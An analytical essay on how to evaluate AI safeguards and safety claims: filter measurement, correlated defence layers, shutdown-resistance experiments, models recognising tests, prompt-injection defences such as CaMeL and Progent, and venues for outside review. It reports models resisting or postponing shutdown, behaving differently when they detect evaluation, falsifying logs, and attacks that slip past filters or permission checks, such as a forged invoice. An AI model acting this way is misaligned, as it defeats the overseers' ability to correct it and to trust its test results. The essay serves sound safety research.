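When a filter is placed in front of a model, either one can refuse a request, and the success rate doesn't show which did. Zhang and colleagues counted the two kinds of refusal separately. When the filter blocks a request, it replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, so they could count its blocks exactly, without a judge. They used a judge only for the model's own refusals. They ran 100 harmful prompts in each condition, with WildGuard in front of two open models.

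| What the filter reads | Blocked by filter | Refused by model | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Any attacker can exploit the gap in the first case, because WildGuard reads only text and a request drawn as an image never reaches it. The third case can't happen in real use, because a filter that could read the plain request would already have defeated the disguise. It happens in tests because the standard code for one defence stores each prompt in a single field, which can't hold both what the attacker sent and what the attacker meant. Zhang and colleagues found the same flaw in four other published test programs. The resulting error can be large. The biggest measured benefit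 of ECSO, a defence for models that read images, was a cut of 63 percentage points in attack success. When ECSO read only what an attacker would really send, the cut was 3 points and not statistically significant.

Measuring how much harm a filter prevents requires a run without it, because the model might have refused the same requests anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that one model refused 91 of 100 harmful requests in images behind a text-only filter that had blocked none of them, so the combination looked safe. Attacks on another model, Pixtral, succeeded 60% of the time without a filter, 59% and 61% with the two text-only filters, and 2% with a filter that could read images. A company that chose a text-only filter because of its results with the first model would get no protection against these attacks if it used the filter with Pixtral.

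In the Shade test of Fable 5.1, 95% of the valid responses to the original attacker came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's classifiers send it requests that look like hacking. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The published figure of 9.26% is the right one for customers, who get both models, but it almost entirely measures Opus 4.8.

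### Layers that fail together

Developers often stack several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two layers each let through 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% get past both. In general, for layers that let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. With two 10% layers, a correlation of 0.5 raises the result from 1% to 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, the second layer adds nothing and the result is 10%.

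Two layers can miss the same attacks even if they work in completely different ways. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and each layer misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are clever and each layer misses 91% of those. Each layer misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, 8.3% of attacks get past both, because most of the clever ones do.

Anthropic describes the probes and the action classifier in auto mode as acting at different points, so that an attack "would have to defeat both independently to succeed". An attack does have to get past both, but someone has to measure the correlation between their failures to know whether the two failure rates can be multiplied.

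Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to measure whether seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, fail independently. They attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests and compared which requests got through. They also ran the same attack twice on the undefended model, and the results of the two runs had a correlation of 0.62, largely because some requests are easier to get answered than others. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from that, so there was no sign that choosing different mechanisms made failures independent. Because the difficulty of the requests explained much of the correlation, the experiment also couldn't show that any pair shares a special weakness.

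These correlations can't go directly into the formula, because Alotaibi and Ahmed wrote a different prompt to beat each safeguard. Two filters might both be beatable on the same request even if no single prompt beats both. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore tested the safeguards on shared prompts and attacked the complete stack. Wherever the data were precise enough to tell, more attacks got through the stack than predicted from the separate results. The stack also refused 83% of harmless requests, more than the predicted 60%.

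Most of the protection from the seven layers came from one, a guard model that classifies prompts and answers. The attack succeeded 74% of the time with no defence, 3% with the guard model, and 65% with a method that votes over altered copies of the prompt. The other five layers made no measurable difference. One of them, a probe of the model's internal activity, was good at telling ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones but blocked none of the attack prompts. The guard model was weaker against a different attack, which got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the budget.

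A second layer helps whenever it blocks something the first lets through, even if the two layers are correlated. But attackers may be able to beat the layers one at a time. If beating each of two layers takes 100 attempts, an attacker who can tell which layer caused a failure may need about 200 attempts to beat both, while one who can't may need 10,000. A reviewer should therefore check whether refusals, error messages or response times reveal which layer acted.

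### What a report must disclose

Published evaluations often omit the details readers need for these calculations. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training. About 80% came with code. But the papers almost never reported running time or computing requirements, rarely tested an attacker who knew about the defence, and often gave too little information about how the defence behaved when there was no attack. Over 73% used one of two small, easy sets of images. When Abad and colleagues tested a selection of the defences on harder data, performance varied widely.

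A report on an attack should disclose at least the following:

- **The system.** The exact model version and settings, every safeguard that was on, and which model or filter produced each response. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" had in fact used extended reasoning, because a default setting had changed.
- **The attack.** Where the attacks came from, which model the attacker practised on, what the attacker knew about the defence, and the budget in attempts, computing power and hours of human work.
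- **The counts.** The number of scenarios, attempts per scenario and successes in each, with an interval that allows for repeats. The report should give success rates for one attempt and for the full budget, and state whether the rate was still rising at the end.
- **The baseline.** The result of an equally strong attack on the undefended model.
- **The judge.** The scoring rule, the judge's error rates on a sample that people checked, and the treatment of unusual cases. Zhang and colleagues, for example, count an empty response as a refusal, which makes sense if a provider's filter removed the answer but not if the connection failed.
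- **The cost.** Refusals of both ordinary and dangerous-sounding harmless requests, and the added time and computing.
- **The exclusions.** Any attacks, scenarios or runs left out of the percentages, with reasons.

All this can fit in a short paragraph, such as this one for an imaginary filter: "With full knowledge of the filter and up to 300 attempts per scenario, we broke 9 of 60 scenarios (15%, 95% interval 7–27%), 2 of them on the first attempt. The same search broke 31 scenarios without the filter. Two people read all the successes and 300 of the failures and found no scoring errors. The filter blocked 6 of 2,000 ordinary requests and 41 of 500 harmless requests that sounded dangerous. We excluded no runs. Three of the nine scenarios broke in the last 100 attempts, so more attempts would probably break more scenarios."

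## How attacks on objectives differ from tests of model behaviour

A reviewer can attack a shutdown formula on paper, but has to run a language model to find out whether it stops when asked. The tests also differ in who the adversary is, what counts as a failure and how widely the result applies, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. The table compares them, using shutdown as the example.

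| | Attack on a formal objective | Test of a model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A formula, such as a utility function with a correction for shutdown | One version of a trained model, with its instructions, tools and filters |
| Adversary | The agent itself, which takes whatever action scores highest | An outsider who chooses inputs, or nobody if the test only samples ordinary situations |
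| Search | Derive the highest-scoring policy in a small invented world | Send inputs and record what the model does |
| Break | One case that meets the assumptions and in which interfering with the button scores higher | A rate of resistance above the agreed limit |
| Repair | Change the formula and derive its consequences again | Retrain the model, reword its instructions or add a filter, then measure again |
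| Reach of the verdict | Any agent that really maximises the formula, including future ones | The tested version, in situations like the tested ones |

A formal attack doesn't require anyone to intend harm. The agent that builds a mechanical arm to press its own button does so because that plan scores highest under its formula. Tests for jailbreaks and prompt injection assume that someone wants the model to fail, but most shutdown tests on language models do not. The tester interrupts a model at work and records whether it stops. A low rate of resistance to these ordinary interruptions therefore doesn't show how much resistance someone could provoke by searching for the worst wording.

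A repair to a formula can remove a failure completely, whereas a repair to a trained model usually only lowers the failure rate, and someone has to measure that rate again after the next update. For example, in every world that meets the assumptions, scoring the button as though an outside force had set it removes the incentive to build the arm, although the repaired formula has other faults.

### Two shutdown experiments

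Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published an experiment in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 in which a model's next request for a mathematics problem would shut it down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable of the thirteen models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when the prompt did not tell them to allow it.

Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced their rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority over every other instruction.

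Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had already tried clearer instructions on three models in 2025. Resistance disappeared when they explained that complying meant continuing to request the next problem. It also disappeared when they told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had been protecting their own survival, that warning should have increased resistance, so unclear or conflicting instructions probably account for much of it. This makes the result less alarming, but an unconditional claim that a model never resists still doesn't hold, because real operators also give unclear instructions.

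*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) turns any recorded session of an AI agent into a shutdown test. It cuts the recording at some point, inserts a shutdown request, gives the conversation to the model under test and records what the model does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which shows whether the request came from the trusted operator. Without this check the test would be ambiguous, because a sudden order to stop might be a prompt injection, and a model that ignores a forged order is behaving well.

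The experiment used seven models and 50 tasks from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 are benchmarks of software tasks, while SWE-chat consists of recorded conversations between developers and coding agents. Six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption per task brought the total to 63,000 tests. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

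Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tests without the signature check, and planted forged requests in files and query results that the agent would read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench, and in its last column stopping is an error.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a forged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
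| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check the source, most models that make fewer errors of one kind make more of the other. Gemini would rank far above Fable 5 on a test that counted only missed shutdowns, but below it on one that counted only forged shutdowns. DeepSeek seems to do fairly well on both, but 5 out of 32 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 33%.

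Doubt about the source doesn't fully explain the failures to stop. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of them came after the test program had confirmed the signature. In one benchmark run, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was finished but not yet submitted. The failure rate in one setting is also a poor guide to the rate in another. Qwen failed to stop in 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench and 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, although both consist of software tasks.

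*ShutdownMod* covers only what happens after the shutdown request arrives, which is the easy part of the formal problem. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operators into never asking would count as fully compliant. So would an indifferent agent whose construction machines ignore the button. Schlatter's experiment is closer to the formal problem because the model can tamper with the shutdown script, which is in its working environment.

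### When a model recognises the test

An attack on an objective derives the agent's behaviour from a formula, so it also covers what the agent does when nobody is watching. A behavioural test covers only what the model does while observed, and the model may behave differently because it recognises the test.

Recent models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were which. They measured the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each closed-source family, the newest model did best. Because the models were asked to make this distinction, the results don't show that they make it unprompted or that it changes what they do.

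There is some evidence that telling a model it is being tested changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment and one added line.

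In 43% of the audit transcripts covered by Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded from readings of the model's internal activity that Mythos treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The share was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Another forum user, cheema (2026), objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the report gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed, so readers can't adjust the audit's results for the effect.

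Models can also behave *worse* in tests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted results substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them substantially in the other. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would respect in real use.

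*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that adjusted the internal activity of two open models to suppress or strengthen their recognition that they were being tested. If recognition had been hiding bad behaviour, suppressing it should have raised the models' self-preservation scores, but neither score rose. One model's reasoning had rarely mentioned a test in the first place, so there may have been little recognition to suppress. Strengthening recognition cut that model's score from 56.7% to 39.9%, so a model that is better at recognising tests might look safer than it is. The other model's score fell whether recognition was suppressed or strengthened, which suggests that the adjustment itself disturbs behaviour.

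Biyani and colleagues tried to make their tests harder to recognise by starting from real conversations. Two judge models estimated how likely each transcript was to be a test. SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.43 before the shutdown exchange and 0.79 with it, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave a reference set of real use. The two benchmarks averaged 0.95 and 0.98. These results are encouraging for SWE-chat, but the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, are older than the Claude and Gemini models under test. Recognition doesn't explain the differences between the three collections, since Terminal-Bench was the easiest to recognise and had the most failures to stop.

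It is more useful for a reviewer to know how much recognising a test changes the result than how often a model recognises tests. The reviewer can run the same test with no hint, with a line saying that it is a test, and with a line naming its purpose. If the rate of the tested behaviour changes between versions, the rate from the unmodified test is a poor guide to real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

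### When training instils something else

A proof about a formal objective describes an agent that maximises the formula. Developers train language models by rewarding behaviour rather than by installing a formula, and more than one disposition can earn the same reward. Suppose a developer rewards a model for stopping on request and monitors every training session. A model that always stops and a model that stops only when it expects monitoring will earn the same reward. A proof that the intended objective is safe can't show which of these models the developer has trained.

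Evidence from OpenAI's o3 suggests this is a practical concern. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined versions of the model from a stage of training that was aimed only at capabilities and included no alignment training. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also reasoned more about how someone might grade or monitor its work. They warn that a model could get through later alignment training by revising its guess about what earns reward instead of acquiring the intended motive.

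One of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests checks whether the model will falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of the capabilities stage and release, bad behaviour in this test fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for the right reasons or stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader.

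### Do the theorems apply to language models?

Some researchers have tried to prove that trained agents will tend to resist shutdown even though nobody knows exactly what goal they have learned. In Thorstad's account of their argument, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) assume that an agent learns some reward function that fits its training, and that all such functions are equally likely. The agent then enters a new situation in which it can shut down or move to states it never visited in training.

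Some reward functions that fit the training make shutting down the best choice. If the reward for being shut down in any such function is swapped with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, shutting down is no longer best, provided the agent gives enough weight to the future. The new function is just as likely as the original, because neither state appeared in training and both functions therefore fit it equally well. If there are nine states the agent can keep returning to, each function that favours shutdown has nine equally likely counterparts that don't, so the chance that the agent will prefer to shut down is at most about one in ten.

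Thorstad objects to the assumption that all these functions are equally likely, which implies that training teaches a model nothing about situations not covered in training. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, because it has learned what theft is. Similarly, a model with experience of shutdown requests will probably honour an unfamiliar one, especially if it is urgent and comes with good reasons. Thorstad also considers the Schlatter experiment weak support for fears of catastrophe, since it is one study of one task and most of the persistent resistance came from one model.

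This seems right about the probabilities. Nothing in the *ShutdownMod* results, which cover seven models and three sets of tasks, suggests that obedience is a rare exception. But Qwen's thirteenfold difference between two benchmarks shows that learned obedience generalises imperfectly even between similar kinds of work.

*The Veto Variable* does not rely on the assumption about probabilities. It argues that almost any goal that takes time is harder to achieve if people can revoke it, so an agent that regards its goal as settled has an incentive to weaken their control. The argument assumes that the agent behaves roughly as though it maximises some objective, which requires its preferences to rank every pair of outcomes, never run in a circle, and meet two further technical conditions. It therefore does not cover an agent with deliberately incomplete preferences, like the one Thornley proposes.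 The paper concedes that an agent with this incentive may not act on it, and that it is still unknown whether current frontier models represent shutdown as undesirable.

The reasons that models gave in *ShutdownMod* only partly match this picture. In 22.0% of the failures to stop on Terminal-Bench, the model said that the task came first, as a theory of goal-directed agents would predict. In 38.6%, it called the request suspicious. The shutdown theorems don't cover an agent that mistakes its operator for an attacker. Stated reasons may not be the real causes, but a reviewer who relied only on the theorems would probably not have thought to add a signature check.

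Harms gives another reason to want theory, which doesn't depend on current models being utility maximisers. A mechanic can change parts until an engine stops grinding, then drive the car to find out whether the fault has gone. Developers of a very powerful AI may not get that chance, because its first failure in real use could be irreversible. They need a theory of how minds work to know which signs to look for and which stresses to expect, just as a mechanic who understands combustion knows to check the exhaust. Harms expects that developers without such a theory will remove the warning signs before they remove the faults, and end up with a system that only looks safer. The log test on o3 is a small example of how this could happen, since the reasoning that would have revealed a bad motive largely disappeared along with the bad behaviour.

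This is a strong argument against relying on tests alone, but a weaker one for relying on existing theory. Harms wants a theory of minds, and theorems about utility maximisers are at best part of that. Harms's own formula also shows that a piece of theory can be badly wrong for a long time without any warning sign.

Reviewers don't have to settle the dispute before using the theorems, because they can turn a formal counterexample into a behavioural test. For the construction machinery, they could ask a coding agent to write a control program in which honouring a stop signal slightly reduces speed, and see whether the agent leaves the signal out. If it never does, under many wordings and with real pressure for speed, that is evidence that the agent in the theorem is a poor model of the coding agent in this respect.

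### Why behaviour is harder to pin down

Tests of language models also lack the clear rules that made research on adversarial images measurable. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two fields. A typical attack on an image classifier could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels and succeeded if the classifier gave a wrong answer. Even with these clear rules, researchers made little progress on that problem in ten years.

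Language models make adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. The problems are harder to define because whether a reply is harmful is a matter of judgement and the attacker may send any text. Asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence, for example, produces harmful text but reveals no real weakness. They are harder to solve because a defender can't prove anything about a property that nobody has defined formally, or search automatically for the worst input. They are harder to evaluate because judges make mistakes and companies update their models without notice, so a researcher who repeats a test may be testing a different system. A defence that uses the judge as its own filter would also score perfectly, even if it let through harmful replies that the judge misses.

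Rando and colleagues wrote that people were still better than programs at finding the worst attacks, but AI attackers have since overtaken most people at prompt injection. The paper also describes a more optimistic view, that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than adversarial images because the defender only has to prevent one kind of behaviour in every context. However, the difficulties with definitions and judges remain even with better attackers.

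Rando and colleagues recommend that research meant to advance understanding focus on small, formally defined problems. Shutdown fits that description better than harmfulness does, because a program can check whether an agent issued another command. Even so, the result depends on how failure is defined. In 18.5% of the recorded failures on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop, mentioned no unfinished work and asked for no delay, but chose the action labelled as postponing. Biyani and colleagues count these as failures, though some may only reflect confusion about the label.

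### Rules that surround a model

Some defences for AI agents put an ordinary program between the model and its tools. The program applies fixed rules to every action, whatever the model has read. A reviewer can analyse those rules much as they would a formal objective, but has to test the parts of the defence that still depend on a model or a person.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. An interpreter, a program that carries out the plan step by step, labels each piece of data with its origin and who may see it, and checks the labels before every tool call. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a contract and email the summary to a colleague. An injection in the contract can't add a step that forwards the user's passwords, because the plan was fixed before the agent read the contract. The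 interpreter's rules can also forbid sending the summary to an address that came from the contract.

According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded on the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% without the defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The guarantee is that injected text can't cause an action that the rules forbid. It depends on several assumptions:

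- The attacker controls only untrusted material, such as emails and web pages. A user who pastes text from a malicious page into the request breaks this assumption.
- Every piece of data has the right label, and the rules forbid every action that would do harm.
- Users decide sensibly when CaMeL asks them to approve an action that depends on untrusted material. Frequent requests make careless approval more likely.

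The guarantee doesn't cover harm done by text alone, such as a poisoned document that leads to a misleading summary. Private data can also leak indirectly, and the CaMeL paper itself demonstrates two ways this can happen. In one, the attacker triggers an error that occurs only when a secret has a certain value, so anyone who can see whether the agent carried on learns something about the secret.

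Progent is easier to add to an existing agent. It checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a list of permissions. The check is deterministic, but a language model writes the permissions and can widen them as the agent reads more. An attacker can therefore try to persuade that model to widen them. Progent's developers reported that it cut the success rate of injections on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In 2026 researchers at LaunchSafe, a company that builds defences of the same general kind, repeated the test using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to run the agent and to write the permissions. They also hand-wrote an adaptive attack that described the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step.

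| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack. The adaptive result is harder to interpret because an attack designed for the defence did worse overall than one that ignored it. The LaunchSafe team suspects that the adaptive attack's gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the 2.6% result partly reflects a weak attack. Nobody tested that wording on the undefended agent, which would have shown whether the team was right.

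The test was also small, covering eight user tasks per application, one weak agent and one hand-made attack. The team ran everything three times with similar results, but repeating the same tasks shows only that the figures are reproducible. The undefended agent ignored every injection in Workspace, so the results there can't show whether the defence works. Without Workspace, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. The defence also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

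The LaunchSafe team says the next attack to try is one that uses only permitted actions, and a reviewer can construct an example without running anything. Progent checks a call's arguments but not where they came from. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email, the permissions may have to allow a payment to whatever account is on the invoice, and a forged invoice would then send the money to the attacker through an authorised call. CaMeL's labels would show that the account number came from an untrusted email, so its interpreter could ask the user to confirm the payment. That stops the theft only if the user notices the wrong account, and a reviewer would have to test users to learn how often they do.

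## Arranging review by outsiders

People who can break a safety mechanism are usually busy, so an author who wants their help should do as much of the preparation as possible before asking.

### What to hand over

Reviewers need the claim sheet first, because without it they have to guess what counts as a break, and the author can later reject their guess. For a formal objective, the author should add the full derivation, including the steps that look obvious, and an example small enough that a reader can calculate every score by hand. For a trained defence, reviewers need the code, the thresholds, the exact model version and the author's own attacks, including the ones that failed. Derya and Sunar had to design their own adaptive attack on JBShield because its developers had not published theirs.

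Reviewers also need an easy way to query the defence. A script that takes a prompt and returns the final answer is enough, if it has a switch that turns the defence off so they can attack the undefended model too. Reviewers need at least as many queries as the defence is claimed to survive. If they are cut off after 200, they can't test a claim that it survives 5,000. The author's list of suspected weaknesses should go in a separate file, which reviewers open only after writing down their own first ideas.

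The reviewers and whoever commissions them should agree in writing, before work starts, that the reviewers may publish what they find. A company whose filter is already in use can reasonably ask them to delay publishing a working attack, but it shouldn't have a veto. With a veto, a company could commission five reviews and release only the two that found no serious breaks, and readers would have no way of knowing about the other three.

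Funders can do more than authors to arrange outside review. They can make this package a condition of a grant, and they can choose and pay the reviewers directly, so that no reviewer's next contract depends on pleasing the author. A laboratory can get part of the same benefit by letting an outside body choose the reviewers and paying them a fixed fee regardless of what they conclude. It could perhaps add a bonus for finding a confirmed way to break the mechanism.

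### Choosing a channel

The entries for depth and speed in this table are rough judgements, because both vary a lot from case to case.

| Channel | Depth | Speed | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comment | Deep for a few popular posts, otherwise slight | Days, or never | None | Readers choose themselves, but often share the author's assumptions |
| Conference review | Limited by deadlines and the pool of reviewers | Months | Little to the author | Organisers choose the reviewers |
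| Journal review | Can include a line-by-line check of a proof | Traditionally slow | From nothing to several thousand dollars | An editor chooses the reviewers |
| Prize contest | Depends on the judges | Months | $66,000 and $274,000 in prizes in two examples below | Depends on who appoints the judges |
| Public attack competition | Many varied attacks, little analysis of causes | Set by the organiser | $20,000 in prizes in the 2025 example, plus running costs | High, since entrants gain from a break |
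| Paid expert | Deepest on a narrow question | Usually weeks | Hundreds of dollars for a report, far more for a long attack | Low if the author pays and can suppress the result |

The founders of the Alignment Forum argue that an online forum can offer much faster and more comprehensive peer review than a conference or journal (quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki by Pablo, 2022). Forums are certainly faster, but the organisers of the Alignment Journal, a new publication, surveyed the existing options and note that forums often lack deep expert review of all but the most popular work, and that universities generally don't reward the time experts spend reviewing there. Harms's formula was on a forum for seventeen months before anyone reported the problem with its minus sign. An author can improve the odds of a careful review by posting the small worked example and asking one narrow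 question about it, such as whether any policy scores higher than obedience.

Conferences guarantee that somebody reads the paper, though perhaps not somebody who knows the subject. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) used to review its papers in a single annual batch for a conference. It switched to year-round submissions in October, explaining that when all reviewers receive their papers at once, assignments depend on who is available, not necessarily on who is an expert. Some papers also weren't reviewed fairly because a reviewer didn't submit a review and the decision couldn't wait. These problems may help explain how so many weak defences against adversarial images passed peer review.

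For a formal objective, a paid expert is probably the best value, because a mathematician working full-time for a few days can settle whether a counterexample exists in a small world. A filter benefits more from a variety of reviewers, which a public competition can provide, as the 2025 one did with over 500 participants. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but these audits do not replace review of a particular method.

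### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal publishes work on the scientific foundations of understanding, predicting and steering AI systems. Under its statement of scope, a submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. A theorem would qualify, as would a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The editors ask for more negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. Harms's correction seems to fit the last description well.

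The same statement rules out much of the work that reviewers of safeguards do. Editors decline benchmark papers and "attack and defense results that do not engage with theory" without sending them to reviewers. A report that a new search breaks a particular filter 90% of the time would therefore need another venue, such as the USENIX Security conference, where Nasr and colleagues published their attacks on twelve defences. A paper that used such attacks to establish something general about filters might qualify.

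The journal started by inviting selected authors and planned to open to everyone in October 2026. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on 22 October that submissions were open, as planned. Around then, the journal's website listed four papers under review, and the journal had found three of the nine reviewers it needed for them. One of the papers surveys the limitations of methods for controlling superintelligent AI, including shutdown buttons and red teaming. It is too early to tell how thorough or fast the journal's reviews will be.

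The journal's most useful innovation for readers is the reviewer abstract, which it now seems to call a review summary. One of the reviewers writes a short public account of each accepted paper's strengths, weaknesses, caveats and relation to earlier work. The instructions ask for specific deficiencies instead of a verdict. For example, Daniel Herrmann warns readers of a paper on decision theory that its theorems rely on strong assumptions and that its framework suits some theories better than others. Someone deciding whether to rely on a safety proof needs this kind of information, which acceptance alone doesn't provide.

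Reviewers had already tried the format on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They were to receive $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent, and $100 for writing the abstract. Each paper had about two and a half reviews, at an average of $300 each, and one abstract, for a total cost of about $850. Reviewers and authors had very little conflict over the abstracts, although the organisers had expected them to argue. Initial reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow. The journal had not yet paid or surveyed the reviewers when it described the trial, so the trial gives little evidence about whether money improved the reviews.

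The journal planned to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and an average of about $3,000 per paper. One proposed formula starts with $100 plus $20 a page and doubles this for an excellent review. It adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for the abstract. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early and with the abstract, would earn $1,500. According to its website, the journal does pay reviewers, with a bonus for being early, but the final rates may differ from those proposed.

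This formula doesn't count appendices, where authors often put the mathematics of safety proofs. A paper with ten pages of text and twenty pages of proofs in an appendix would earn its reviewer a base fee of $300, compared with $700 if the proofs were in the main text. The organisers foresaw difficulties with long appendices and may adjust the page count. Until they do, authors who want someone to check a proof should put it in the main text.

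Criticism can also get lost when the paper is never published. If the author and reviewers can't agree on the abstract, the author may withdraw the paper, and the journal then publishes nothing. The tentative rules still let reviewers adapt their own comments and post them publicly, which preserves much of their freedom to publish. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw should post their comments this way.

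An author can suggest reviewers, but editors will typically invite no more than one of them. Any researcher can volunteer to review through the website. The editors come from a small field. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of *The Off-Switch Game*, is one of the eight senior editors, so a refutation of that paper ought to go to one of the other seven. The journal had not settled its policy on conflicts of interest when it published its plans, but a member of its advisory board can now hear complaints against editors.

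### What prize contests produced

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report truthfully what it knows when people can't check its answers. In the standard example, a thief steals a diamond and hacks the security camera so the diamond still seems to be there. A model that predicts the camera's pictures may know about the theft. ARC wants a "direct translator", which reports what the model knows, but training may instead produce a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers whenever people can see what has happened, so rewarding correct answers in those cases doesn't favor one over the other.

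The rules in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Prizes for ELK proposals* are a good model for anyone organising adversarial review. ARC published the properties of the world that had defeated every earlier proposal. A new proposal won at least $5,000 if nobody could break it without a new counterexample. Whenever ARC posted another counterexample in the comments, later entries had to survive that one too. Entrants could send a rough outline and, if ARC had time, learn whether they were on the right track.

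ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. One group of proposals rewarded the model for giving varied answers. A human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or the camera is hacked, since the video is identical, while a direct translator gives different answers. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories consistent with the video. Its answers vary but are unrelated to the truth. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals received only honourable mentions.

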